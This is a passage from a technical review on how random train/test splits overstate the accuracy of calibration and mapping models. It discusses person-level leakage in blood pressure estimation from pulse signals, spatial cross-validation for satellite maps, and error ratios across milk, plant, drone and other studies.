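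Potail and colleagues describe a similar case, a 2022 model called PPG2ABP with reported errors of 5.73 mmHg for systolic pressure and 3.45 mmHg for diastolic pressure (the lowest pressure between beats). A later inspection of its code found that it split overlapping windows at random. Both models used a public data set from the University of California, Irvine (UCI). *The role of dataset integrity, calibration and signal quality* (Fritzsche and Senner, 2026) reports that this set lacks patient identifiers, so developers cannot reliably keep each patient's data on one side of the split. *Examining the challenges of blood pressure estimation via photoplethysmogram* (Mehta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) also found leakage in many earlier papers.

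### The same people, new people and other data sets

Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2025), in *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*, compared three kinds of test using PulseDB, a collection of ten-second segments from patients in surgery or intensive care. All errors below are mean absolute errors (MAE, the average size of the errors regardless of sign) in mmHg, written as systolic/diastolic.

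| Test set | One value for everyone | Small network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people as in training | 16.66/9.85 | 14.66/9.20 | 9.43/5.98 |
| New people | 16.48/9.75 | 13.88/8.52 | 13.97/8.51 |

The deep network's systolic error was 1.48 times as high on new people as on people in its training set. A smaller training set cannot explain much of this, because the two training sets were almost the same size, with about 812,000 segments from 2,494 people and 802,000 from 2,217. The new people were not harder to predict either, since predicting the same value for everyone worked about equally well in both tests. Most of the increase must come from training without the test patients' own data.

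The small network was no more accurate when the same people were in both the training and test sets. The deep network's error was more than 5 mmHg lower than the small network's when the people tested were also in the training set, but no lower when they were new. This supports Passos's argument about spectra that related samples favour flexible networks.

A model that can identify individual patients should at least be more accurate than a constant guess for each patient, such as their mean pressure. *Machine-learning for photoplethysmography analysis* (Moulaeifard, Coquelin and colleagues, 2025) reports such a baseline, apparently each patient's median, for the surgical part of PulseDB.

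| Prediction for known surgical patients | Error |
|---|---|
| One value for everyone | 14.91/9.52 |
| Each patient's own typical pressure | 10.72/5.78 |
| Deep network | 9.09/6.09 |

For systolic pressure, predicting each patient's typical value achieves 72% of the network's improvement over predicting a single value for everyone. For diastolic pressure, the network did slightly worse than the patient's typical value. Readers could not learn this from the 9.09/6.09 figures alone.

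For the third kind of test, Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff applied their networks to four other data sets. The table gives the results for the deep network trained on all of PulseDB with the new-people split, and the lowest errors from any of nine training sets. The last column roughly estimates the systolic error from guessing 120 mmHg, about the average in PulseDB, for everyone. The estimate uses the published means and standard deviations and assumes normal distributions.

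| Data set | Trained on all of PulseDB | Best of nine training sets | Guessing 120 (systolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors (intensive care) | 21.15/9.77 | 16.27/8.61 | 21 |
| UCI (intensive care) | 24.73/10.36 | 19.70/10.35 | 13 |
| PPGBP (people with cardiovascular conditions) | 25.03/8.21 | 18.69/8.21 | 18 |
| BCG (mostly healthy people) | 14.99/7.08 | 10.05/5.90 | 12 |

The network trained on all of PulseDB predicted systolic pressure no better than the guess on any of the four external data sets. The abstract gives a more favourable range of 10.0 to 18.6 mmHg, apparently based on the best training set for each test. A developer could not choose that training set without reference values from the new data set. The Sensors data are not fully external, because they come from the same intensive care database as part of PulseDB and may include some of the same patients.

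Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff found that errors tended to be larger when the range of pressures in the test data differed more from that in the training data. The pulse signals may differ too. Weber-Boisvert, Gosselin and Sandberg (2023), in *Intensive care photoplethysmogram datasets and machine-learning for blood pressure estimation*, compared intensive care recordings with 219 recordings made under controlled conditions. Potail and colleagues report that models trained on either set lost nearly all their predictive power when tested on the other.

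### A narrow range of pressures

Mathew, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing PPG-Based Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Methods*, report much lower errors of 4.75/2.90 for known people and 6.34/4.34 for new ones. They describe their 1,103 subjects as healthy adults, but selected them from hospital databases by age, weight and normal blood pressure. Systolic pressure had a standard deviation of only about 9 mmHg, so guessing the average would give an error of about 7. On new people, the best model had an R² of 0.21 for systolic pressure and 0.00 for diastolic.

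Mathew and colleagues also gave the networks each person's age, sex and body mass index. This reduced the best network's systolic error by 21% for known people, from 6.01 to 4.75, but by less than 1% for new people. They suggest that the networks overfitted to individuals' demographic patterns. This is plausible, because the three values are the same in all of a person's segments and make that person easier to recognise.

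Mathew and colleagues conclude that the model is accurate enough for home use because its errors on known people are within the usual limits for cuff devices: a mean error of at most 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of at most 8 mmHg. But the participants' pressures varied so little that always guessing the average would meet both limits for diastolic pressure and nearly meet them for systolic. The standard that sets these limits also requires people with high and low pressures. As Fritzsche and Senner apply it, at least 20% should have a systolic pressure of 140 mmHg or more, but Mathew and colleagues excluded everyone above 130 mmHg.

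### Splitting by record or by person

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) made the best-known argument for holding out whole people, in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. They used phone recordings of 30 people sitting, standing, lying, walking and going up and down stairs, and trained random forests to identify the activity. With a random split by record, the error rate was about 2%, even with two people in the data. When they split by person, it was 27% with two people and two folds, and about 7% with 30 people and 30 folds.

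Each person performed all six activities, so recognising the person could not reveal the activity. The forest probably benefited from training on records of how the same person walks or sits. In a diagnosis, recognising the person can be enough to get the label right, as in the depression and Parkinson's recordings described earlier. Saeb and colleagues illustrate this with two healthy people who walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second and two people with Parkinson's disease who walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed does not separate the groups, but with ten records per person, a random split gives an accuracy of 100%.

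They also simulated patients and healthy people whose measurements combined a disease effect, a personal offset and variation between records, then tested the trained models on ten more simulated people. Splitting by person gave an error close to that on these new people, while splitting by record gave a far lower one. The gap shrank as they added people, because individuals became harder to recognise.

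Of the 62 papers on phones and wearable sensors in one review, 28 split their data by record. The median reported error was 5.6% in these papers and 13.0% in those that split by person. The papers studied different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference. *Towards trustworthy AI-driven cuffless blood pressure monitoring*, a review from June 2026, found validation by person in only 34 of 86 blood pressure studies.

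Max Little, who had reviewed the paper by Saeb and colleagues, objected in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. Little also argued that records can cluster by person without depending on each other. In one clinical data set, the average correlation between a person's successive records was only 0.06. If every record is an independent draw from one mixture of people, a random split satisfies the standard theory of cross-validation, while a split by person gives the training and test sets different distributions.

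The mathematics is right for further records from the people already recruited, and Rabinowicz and Rosset also found a random split unbiased in that case. A new patient is not drawn from that mixture of people. If the mixture is the whole population, the records are not independent draws, because each person contributes a group of them. Even when the correlation between successive records, measured within each person, is low, all of that person's records still have something in common.

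Gaël Varoquaux, another reviewer of the paper, also distinguishes between diagnosing new patients and tracking known ones. Varoquaux advises against leaving out one case at a time, because such small test sets give poor estimates of the error, and recommends repeated splits that hold out at least 10% of the data.

Under-fitting is a reasonable concern when a study has only a few people, but it cannot explain the PulseDB gap, because both training sets had more than 2,000 people. As Little points out, splitting by person does not remove every false clue. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a model can score well on new people by detecting age. Little's suggestion to try both splits and look for the cause if the results differ is useful for finding a problem, but it does not settle which error to publish.

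In their reply, Saeb and colleagues accept that splitting by person can still overstate accuracy, because developers adjust their models after seeing the test results. They maintain that splitting by record would let a small study appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses.

### When users supply their own readings first

A maker may ask every buyer to take a few cuff readings before using the device. A test of the device can then fairly use training data from the same person, as long as those data were recorded before the test data. Saeb and colleagues point out that a random split by record breaks this condition, even when the aim is to follow a known patient, because the model is also trained on the patient's later records.

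*Peak-Independent Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Using a Smart Sock* (2026) describes one of its tests as monitoring after an initial calibration, in which the model has seen a person's "prior windows". But the study assigned individual windows to stratified folds, which does not by itself put the training windows before the test windows. Fritzsche and Senner's design is closer to real use because they set aside each person's first three, six or nine segments as calibration data and keep them out of the training, validation and test sets.

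A test on surgical patients in *Context-Augmented, Session-Calibrated Blood Pressure Tracking from Photoplethysmography* (Adewumi and Oladunni, 2026) gives some indication of how much the order matters. Predicting later pressures by repeating the value from three early windows gave an error of 25.3/13.1. Using each patient's typical pressure had given 10.72/5.78 on patients from the same hospital database, VitalDB. The two studies selected their patients differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the difference probably arises because pressure changes during an operation and a median over the whole recording includes later values that are unavailable at the start.

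Adewumi and Oladunni's main experiment used data from 653 people in a study of wearable sensors. Each person supplied three cuff readings, and the models predicted later readings, up to 44 minutes afterwards on the same visit and 21 to 33 hours afterwards on a return visit. They trained the models on data from other people and added the inputs in steps.

| Information used | Error |
|---|---|
| Mean of the three initial readings, kept unchanged | 9.79/6.77 |
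| Model with initial readings and elapsed time | 8.43/6.47 |
| The same, with posture and activity | 7.92/6.26 |
| The same, with the pulse signal | 7.71/6.13 |

Adding the pulse signal to the model's other inputs reduced the error by only 0.21/0.14 mmHg. Elapsed time helped more, probably because the study followed a set protocol of rest, exercise and other tasks, so the time partly indicated what a person was doing. People wearing a device at home follow no such protocol. Posture and activity also came from the study's records, and a real device would have to detect them itself.

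Frequent cuff readings can also make a device look more accurate than its optical sensor is. An earlier version of Adewumi and Oladunni's model reduced the systolic error by 26%. About 84% of that improvement came from replacing the initial readings with the most recent cuff reading, which was sometimes only minutes old.

Calibration data from earlier the same day may be too close in time to the test. *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements*, a 2025 review, counts it as leakage if the training and test data include measurements of the same person from the same 24 hours. It treats cuff readings used to tune the device near the time of the test as calibration, separate from the training data. This distinction is reasonable if users will also take a cuff reading near the time of each measurement, but a device calibrated once a month needs to be tested a month after calibration.

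Even with the right order, a plot of all predictions against all cuff readings can mislead, because calibration has already placed each person near the correct level. *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap* recommends plotting the predicted change since calibration against the change measured by the cuff. On that plot, a device that only repeats each person's initial reading produces a flat line at zero.

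## Satellite and map models: how to draw the blocks, and when they overstate the error

A satellite sensor records how strongly the ground or the sea reflects sunlight in a few wavelength bands. A calibration model converts these readings into a quantity such as tonnes of wood per hectare. To train it, researchers match each field measurement with the satellite reading for the same place and, if the quantity changes quickly, the same day. They then apply the model to every cell of the image, including large areas where nobody has taken measurements.

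A map's developer therefore knows in advance where the model will be used and how far each place is from the training data. Researchers have still disagreed sharply about how to test such models.

### Spatial correlation and block size

Nearby points are related because they share weather, soil and history. Field campaigns also tend to sample in clusters. For example, a research ship takes a string of samples on one cruise, and foresters survey the concessions where a company plans to log. A random split of such data puts most test points close to related training points.

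To find out how far the relation extends, researchers take all pairs of points a distance h apart and calculate the semivariance

γ(h) = ½ · mean of (z₁ − z₂)²

where z₁ and z₂ are the values at the two points. The semivariance is small for close neighbours and usually rises with distance until it levels off. The distance at which it levels off is the range of spatial correlation. A common rule is to separate test and training points by more than this range.

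Suppose a lake has 36 sampling stations spaced 10 km apart on a square grid, and the developer holds out a block of nine in the north-west corner as the test set. Below, each dot is a training station, and each number is the distance in kilometres from a test station to the nearest training station.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 30 | 20 | 10 | · | · | · |
| **B** | 20 | 20 | 10 | · | · | · |
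| **C** | 10 | 10 | 10 | · | · | · |
| **D** | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| **E** | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| **F** | · | · | · | · | · | · |

Five of the nine test stations are still only 10 km from a training station, because they lie along the edge of the block. The next table counts the distances after every block has been the test set once.

| Held out at a time | Stations tested at 10 km | At 20 km | At 30 km |
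|---|---|---|---|
| one station | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| block of 2 × 2 | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| block of 3 × 3 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| half the grid | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If the range of correlation is 25 km, even holding out half the grid leaves only a third of the test stations farther than that from the training stations. Whether the developer should want such a test depends on the area being mapped. Any point between the stations is at most about 7 km from one of them, so leaving out one station at a time is already a slightly harder test than filling in the map. For an unsampled bay 60 km away, all four tests are too easy.

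### Chlorophyll in the Baltic Sea

A map's true error is normally unknown, so it is hard to check which test estimates it best. Stock (2025), in *Choosing blocks for spatial cross-validation*, solved this by using synthetic values for chlorophyll, the pigment that indicates how much algae the water contains. These values were a weighted average of a computer simulation of the Baltic Sea (60%) and an existing satellite product (40%), so they were available across the whole sea. The study used real satellite readings in five wavelength bands and the real places and dates of 2,728 ship measurements, but replaced the measured chlorophyll with the synthetic values.

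Stock drew 2,000 random selections of whole cruises and kept the 1,426 on which every blocking method worked. Each contained 200 to 1,500 points. Stock trained three models on each selection: a straight line based on the ratio of two bands, a random forest using all the bands, and a random forest that also used the map coordinates. Stock calculated the true error on more than 380,000 randomly chosen cells covering the whole sea and period.

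The blocks were squares or hexagons from 2 to 300 km across, and software assigned them to folds at random, systematically or in a checkerboard pattern. Stock also tried the sea's official subbasins and two sets of bands running from south to north. In the table, the RMSE is for the base-10 logarithm of the concentration, and the second figure is the absolute percentage difference.

| Test | Band ratio | Random forest | Forest with coordinates |
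|---|---|---|---|
| True error, whole sea | 0.18 / 40% | 0.21 / 49% | 0.22 / 54% |
| Random ten-fold | 0.17 / 31% | 0.18 / 33% | 0.14 / 24% |
| Best squares or hexagons | 0.18 / 35% | 0.21 / 41% | 0.17 / 31% |
| 80 km bands | 0.18 / 34% | 0.20 / 40% | 0.16 / 30% |
| Wider bands | 0.19 / 36% | 0.22 / 45% | 0.17 / 34% |
| Subbasins | 0.20 / 38% | 0.23 / 47% | 0.19 / 37% |

Random cross-validation understated every error. Holding out subbasins overstated the RMSE of the first two models by about 10% and understated that of the third by about 14%. The row for the best squares or hexagons overstates how well they would work in practice, because Stock identified the best settings by comparing them with the true error, which a developer could not do.

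Block size mattered far more than the other settings. With blocks of at least 200 km, for instance, the estimate of the random forest's percentage error was 25% too low for hexagonal blocks and 24% too low for square ones. The right size was hard to determine beforehand. The semivariance of the satellite readings was still rising at 500 km, which suggested only that the blocks should be large. Correlograms, which plot the correlation between points against their distance, were more useful and levelled off at 200 to 300 km. Stock also suggests trying a series of sizes to see how the estimated error changes.

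The blocks were less successful at choosing a model. The band ratio had a lower true RMSE than both forests in 99% of the data sets. Between the band ratio and the plain forest, tests with large blocks identified the better model more than 98% of the time, compared with 93% for random cross-validation. When the forest with coordinates was added as a third option, random cross-validation wrongly favored it in over 99% of the data sets. Holding out subbasins worked best, but it still led to the same wrong choice in more than 80% of the data sets when judged by RMSE, and in more than half when judged by percentage error.

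In the table, the forest with coordinates had an average RMSE of 0.19 when subbasins were held out, and the band ratio had 0.20, but their true errors were 0.22 and 0.18. Blocking therefore reduced but did not remove the bias toward complex models, a bias that also appeared in the oat data. One likely reason is that a developer can hold out only places with measurements, while the map also covers waters with hardly any, such as the Bothnian Bay in the far north, where the errors were among the highest.

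### Forest biomass in central Africa

Two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon show opposite regional patterns in central Africa, although the models behind both had performed well in tests. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) blamed the tests in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They converted forest inventories of 11.8 million trees in five countries into biomass per hectare and averaged the plots within each square-kilometre cell. After removing unsuitable cells, they had 28,225. They then trained a random forest to predict biomass from nine satellite variables and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil.

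For the spatial test, they grouped the cells into 44 clusters, each at most 150 km across, and held out whole clusters.

| Test | R² | RMSE (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Spatial clusters held out | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the mean everywhere | – | 82 |

The error ratio is 1.37, and the model was barely better than predicting the mean. The R² of 0.14 is a squared correlation and would be about 0.11 by the definition used earlier.

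Ploton and colleagues then measured how accuracy falls with distance. They predicted 1,000 test cells one at a time, each time removing all training cells within a certain radius of the test cell, and repeated this with radii from 0 to 150 km in steps of 10 km. R² was about 0.50 without a buffer, about 0.15 at 50 km and practically zero beyond 100 km. This agrees with the roughly 120 km range of spatial correlation in biomass.

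A random forest given only the map coordinates did about as well at every distance. The satellite and environmental variables could also predict a cell's coordinates with an error of about 25 km. The model could therefore infer a cell's location and return the biomass of its neighbours, much as the models for brain recordings identified people. The satellite data may have added little, because such readings stop responding to biomass above roughly 100 tonnes per hectare and these forests averaged 296.

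Modellers often check a model's remaining errors for spatial correlation, but that check would have missed the problem here. After random cross-validation the errors showed no spatial correlation, because the random forest had already fitted it. Ploton and colleagues concluded that treating randomly chosen test points as new observations is "inherently invalid in a geospatial context".

### The case for a probability sample

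Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) rejected this conclusion in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They define a map's accuracy as its RMSE over all N cells, which is a fixed but unknown number. If a field team visits n cells drawn at random from the whole map, every cell has the same chance of selection, so the sample's mean squared error equals the map's on average over repeated draws. Some test cells will be close to training cells, but on average their share will match the share in the whole map. The argument does not require the values at neighbouring cells to be independent.

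More complicated designs also work if they produce a probability sample, meaning that every cell has a chance of selection and the team knows that chance for the cells it visits. The sample's precision depends mainly on the number of cells sampled and hardly on the size of the map. With 100 sampled cells and roughly normal errors, the standard error of the RMSE is about 7% of the RMSE. A random subset of clustered field data is not a probability sample of the map, because cells far from any field campaign had no chance of selection.

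Wadoux and colleagues compared the methods by treating an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, 928 by 1,642 km, as the truth. They selected 500 training cells, trained a random forest on 28 environmental and satellite variables, and compared each estimate of the RMSE with the true value. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns. They plotted the errors but did not tabulate them, so only their direction and rough size are available.

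| Training cells | Random cross-validation | Spatial clusters held out | 350 km buffer | New probability sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | nearly unbiased | too high | far too high | unbiased |
| Random | nearly unbiased | too high | far too high | unbiased |
| Clustered | too low | too high | far too high | unbiased |

The buffer's poor result is unsurprising. With 500 random cells in an area of this size, the average distance from a point on the map to the nearest training cell is about 28 km. The buffered test predicted every cell from data at least 350 km away, and could remove up to a quarter of the training cells. Wadoux and colleagues had followed Ploton and colleagues, who set the buffer slightly longer than the range of spatial correlation. That range is a property of the forest and does not reflect where the training cells are, which affects how hard it is to fill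 in the map.

Wadoux and colleagues concluded that nobody should use spatial cross-validation to assess map accuracy. Their simulation does not support so broad a conclusion, because it did not include a map with large unsampled regions. Members of the same team later tested such a case in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022). They took samples of about 5,000 points from maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe, using five sampling patterns. Holding out spatial blocks overstated the error in four of the patterns. The fifth copied the layout of the African forest plots, with dense clusters and wide gaps. For that pattern, the blocked test came closest to the true error, and slightly understated it for biomass. Most of the other estimates were far too low.

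Blocking was therefore a reasonable choice for data laid out like those of Ploton and colleagues, though European and African forests may differ in other ways. But their R² of 0.14 does not apply to the whole map, because predictions should be more accurate close to the plots. To account for this, they drew a second map showing the R² expected at each place, given its distance to the nearest plot.

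### Matching the test to the map

Milà and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the distances between test and training points should match those between the map's cells and the training points. Their method left out one point at a time, which was slow. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, developed a version with k folds:

1. Calculate the distance from each prediction point on the map to the nearest training point.
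2. Check whether the training points are closer to each other than the prediction points are to them. If they aren't, use random folds.
3. Otherwise, group the training points into clusters, merge the clusters into k folds, and repeat this with many different numbers of clusters.
4. Choose the folds whose test distances best match the distances from step 1.

They measure the match by

W = ∫ |F_test(r) − F_map(r)| dr

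where F(r) is the share of points whose nearest training point is at most r away. A small W means a good match. In the lake example, W for mapping the water between the stations is 6.2 km when single stations are left out and 11.7 km with blocks of 3 × 3. For an unsampled strip of water 30 km wide beside the grid, where the distances run from 0 to about 30 km, the order reverses, with 8.3 km for single stations and 3.5 km for the blocks. The same 36 stations therefore need different splits for different maps.

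In a simulation with 100 training points on the Iberian Peninsula, the matched folds estimated the error fairly reliably for all five sampling patterns. Random folds failed with clustered points, and ordinary spatial folds usually overstated the error. The quality of the match explained at least 60% of the variation in how far the estimated errors were from the true ones. In a second simulation, with the European biomass data, the quality of the match explained only 28%, so distance is evidently only part of what makes a prediction difficult. The matched folds also understated the error for strongly clustered samples in that simulation.

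Test stations can also overstate a map's error when they are concentrated where the errors are largest. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) examines a model of nitrogen dioxide across Germany based on 503 monitoring stations, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of the country. The variance of the errors was about three times as high in towns as in the countryside. If the mean squared error is 3 in towns and 1 elsewhere, it averages 2 over the stations but 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.04 over the map. The RMSE for the map is then about 28% lower than the RMSE for the stations.

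Random and spatial folds both count every station equally, so neither corrects this. Brenning and Suesse instead weighted the squared errors so that the test points matched the map in distance, population density and terrain. Their error estimates were typically 15 to 35% lower than those of the other methods. The true error for Germany is unknown, and the weighted result depends heavily on a few rural stations, with an effective sample size of only 63. In their simulations, where the true error was known, weighting combined with buffers of varying size was nearly unbiased for random, clustered and unbalanced samples. Distance matching removed the bias only for clustered samples.

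Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, repeated the Amazon simulation with two more sampling patterns. Distance matching was reliable for every pattern except the one that left a whole region unsampled, where even the spatial and distance-matched folds understated the error. They recommend restricting the map and its published error to the "area of applicability", where the input variables resemble the training data about as closely as the test points did in cross-validation. With random folds this area is much smaller, so a low error from random cross-validation may be correct but apply to only a small part of the map.

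### Which test suits which purpose

Wadoux and colleagues are right that a probability sample is the best way to estimate the average error over a mapped area, and no later method improves on it. But ecologists often cannot afford one or cannot reach the selected places, so they have to use the data they have. The suitable split then depends on where those data come from.

| Purpose | Field data | Suitable test |
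|---|---|---|
| Average error over the map | new visits possible | probability sample |
| Average error over the map | spread evenly or at random over it | random cross-validation |
| Average error over the map | clustered or unbalanced, but covering most conditions | matched distances or weighted errors |
| Error in a region without field data | none from that region | whole regions held out, at similar distances |
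| Choice between models for sparsely sampled areas | clustered | large blocks |

Ploton and colleagues are right about the fourth purpose. A forest manager 100 km from the nearest plot needs to know the error at that distance. The average error over the whole map could hide it, even if a probability sample had estimated that average perfectly. The manager could estimate the error directly with a probability sample of the unsampled region alone.

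Holding out regions is the best substitute when such visits are impossible, but it can overstate or understate the error, because the held-out regions may be harder or easier to predict than the new one. The soil models for Montana failed at two of six sites that had looked similar beforehand. The Baltic results also showed that if a complex model scores only slightly better than a simpler one with large blocks, the simpler one may well be more accurate over the whole map.

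## How large the optimism is across studies

In most of the cases described so far, the error on new groups was between one and two times the error under a random split. The studies use different measures, so comparing their results requires some conversion.

### Converting R² and RPD to an error ratio

Some studies publish only R². If the random and blocked scores cover the same samples, the conversion used for the Michigan soils applies:

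error ratio = √((1 − R² blocked) / (1 − R² random))

There, SARE's R² values of 0.58 with random folds and 0.22 on new farms gave √(0.78/0.42), or 1.36.

If the two scores cover different samples, one has to multiply the result by the ratio of the standard deviations of their reference values. With the same two R² values but a 20% smaller spread among the blocked samples, the error ratio would be only 1.09. The formula also fails if R² is a squared correlation, because constant offsets don't affect a correlation. For the African forests the difference is small (1.35 from the squared correlations, 1.37 from the errors), but it would be large for a model with a large bias.

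A fall in R² can understate the loss of accuracy. A drop from 0.95 to 0.90 means a 41% larger error, a slightly bigger increase than on the Michigan farms. The error ratio has less room to rise when the model is weak to begin with. If a model does no better than guessing the mean on new groups, its error ratio is 1/√(1 − R² random), which is 4.5 for a random-split R² of 0.95 but only 1.5 for 0.58. A low ratio may therefore belong to a model that was poor under both tests.

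Agricultural researchers often report the RPD, which is the standard deviation of the reference values divided by the RMSE. If that standard deviation is the same in the random and blocked tests, the ratio of blocked to random RMSE equals the random RPD divided by the blocked RPD.

### Milk from three farms

In *Robustness of near-infrared calibration models for the prediction of milk constituents*, Melfsen, Hartung and Haeussermann (2012) measured fat, protein and lactose in raw milk with near-infrared light during milking. They collected 3,119 spectra from 354 milkings on three farms over six months. That is about nine spectra per milking, so with a random split, nearly every test spectrum has others from the same milking in the training set.

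With random splits, the RPD was about ten for fat, five for protein and three for lactose. When Melfsen and colleagues trained on the first two thirds of the visits to a farm and tested on the rest, the RPD fell to about two for protein and one for lactose, so the lactose model did no better than guessing the mean. The errors were therefore roughly 2.5 times as large for protein and 3 times as large for lactose as with random splits. These ratios are approximate because the RPDs are rounded, and because milk from the later visits may have varied less than milk from the whole period, which would lower the RPD even if the error stayed the same.

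Models trained on two farms predicted the third more accurately than models trained on a farm's early visits predicted its later ones, even though one would expect a new farm to be harder. Melfsen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the greater variety of feed and cows in the two-farm training data. Those training sets were also larger, with 1,800 to 2,250 spectra compared with about 590 to 880 from the earlier visits to a single farm, going by the sample counts in slides by Melfsen. Narrow training data therefore probably explains part of the gap in accuracy between random splits and later-visit tests.

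### Plant biomass and unfamiliar species

Godin, Agneessens and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction of chemical characteristics of fibrous plant biomasses*, estimated 21 characteristics, such as protein and lignin, from near-infrared spectra of up to 1,377 samples of maize, hemp, switchgrass and other crops. They compared ordinary PLS with a local method, which finds the library spectra most similar to each new sample (typically about 100) and fits a separate PLS model to only those spectra.

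Both methods were tested by leave-one-out cross-validation and then on independent samples, either from other sites, years or harvest periods, or from plant species absent from the training data. The table gives the median ratio of the error in each independent test to the cross-validation error. The medians for the separate methods are calculated from the published ratios.

| Test | PLS | Local method | Both |
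|---|---|---|---|
| New site, year or harvest period | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| New species | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.86 |

For three of the 21 characteristics, PLS had a lower error on the new sites and years than in cross-validation. The local method lost more accuracy than PLS. Its protein error in cross-validation was 0.33 grams per 100 grams of dry matter, compared with 0.46 for PLS, but on new species the two errors were almost equal, at 0.63 and 0.65.

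These ratios probably understate the problem for a user. Godin and colleagues based their errors on the median deviation, which is unaffected by how bad the worst predictions are. For new species, they also subtracted each species' median bias, which a user could do only after analysing some samples of that species in the laboratory.

### Drone flights

Developers of drone motion models face the same choice of split because they usually cut long flights into short windows, though these are not strictly calibration models. In *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, Shulman (2026) studied a neural network that uses a 27-gram drone's current state and motor commands to predict its state a hundredth of a second later. Repeating this 100 times predicts the drone's position after one second.

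Shulman trained two versions of the network, each on 16,000 windows. The first saw no data from the 26 test flights. For the second, Shulman replaced 4,000 of the windows with windows from those flights, about 90% of them from the stretches used in the test. Because both versions predicted the same stretches and trained on the same amount of data, the difference in their accuracy measures only the benefit of related samples, which few of the other comparisons can isolate.

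The position error after one second was 0.262 metres with the test flights in training and 0.299 metres without them, a ratio of 1.14. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.0735 to +0.0011 metres. Shulman had decided in advance to count the effect as confirmed only if the whole interval lay below zero, and so reports a negative result. Training on the test flights probably still helped, because the intervals after half a second and two seconds excluded zero. But the benefit was modest, given that the network had trained on most of the test data. Perhaps a flight's own data add little because the same physics governs every flight.

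### The cases side by side

Errors are RMSEs unless the table states otherwise.

| Data | What related samples share | Random split | Blocked or external test | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone in California, random forest | station and period | 2.7 ppb | 13.5 ppb | 5.0 |
| Milk lactose | farm visit | RPD 3 | RPD 1 | about 3 |
| Milk protein | farm visit | RPD 5 | RPD 2 | about 2.5 |
| Soil organic carbon, Montana | site | 1.26 g/kg | 2.53 g/kg | 2.0 |
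| Oat flour, next harvest | harvest | 0.40 | 0.78 | 1.95 |
| Plant biomass, new species | species | 21 quantities | 21 quantities | 1.86 (median) |
| Systolic blood pressure, deep network | person | 9.43 mmHg (MAE) | 13.97 mmHg (MAE) | 1.48 |
| Mango dry matter, 2018 | season | 0.609 points | 0.843 points | 1.38 |
| Forest biomass, central Africa | area | 56.5 t/ha | 77.5 t/ha | 1.37 |
| Soil nitrogen, Michigan | farm | R² 0.58 | R² 0.22 | 1.36 |
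| Plant biomass, new site or year | site, year or harvest period | 21 quantities | 21 quantities | 1.25 (median) |
| Baltic chlorophyll, random forest | area of sea | 0.18 (log units) | 0.21 (true error) | 1.17 |
| Drone position after 1 second | flight | 0.262 m | 0.299 m | 1.14 |
| Oat flour, new samples | physical sample | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.07 |
| Systolic blood pressure, small network | person | 14.66 mmHg (MAE) | 13.88 mmHg (MAE) | 0.95 |
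| Depression from brain recordings | person | AUC 0.9996 | AUC 0.939 | no ratio |
| Ovarian cancer survival from gene activity | study | AUC 0.717 | AUC 0.682 | no ratio |
| Leukaemia from blood cell images | patient | AUC about 0.04 higher | – | no ratio |
| Six gases over three years | batch | 2% wrong | 16% wrong | no ratio (different studies) |
| Ten gases in a wind tunnel | recording period | 94.3% right before release | impossible | no ratio |
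| Blood glucose through the skin | time course | – | – | no random baseline |
| Fine particles in Denver, random forest | period | – (training error 1.5 µg/m³) | 3.9 µg/m³ | no random baseline |

About half of the ratios are below 1.4. An average would mean little because the ratios measure different things. The drone ratio reflects only the benefit that a random test gets from related samples, whereas the oat, milk and mango ratios also reflect real change between periods. The ozone ratio is so high largely because measurements from neighbouring minutes made the random test easy.

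The AUC rows have no ratio because AUC does not measure the size of an error. Dividing the shortfalls from a perfect score would give a ratio of about 150 for the depression recordings, because the random-split score is almost perfect. The leukaemia result comes from *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026). Its comparison of splits used classifiers built on features from a network that had not been trained on these images, which limits how closely the classifiers can fit individual patients.

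### What the broad surveys measure

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) is the published version of the 2022 survey described earlier. It lists 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. The list covers data with related samples, because Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test data as a type of leakage. But they collected papers in which other researchers had already found leakage, so the list cannot show how common leakage is or how much it usually changes the error. They re-analysed one topic themselves, the prediction of civil wars, and found that the complex models did no better than logistic regression once the errors were corrected.

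*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect by introducing one mistake at a time into the analysis of 2,047 public data sets with two possible outcomes.

| Mistake | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling or compressing the inputs using all the data | less than 0.005 |
| Choosing the best of ten model configurations on the test set | 0.040 |
| Random instead of time-ordered split (14 data sets) | 0.023 |
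| Random instead of grouped split (1 data set) | 0.01 |

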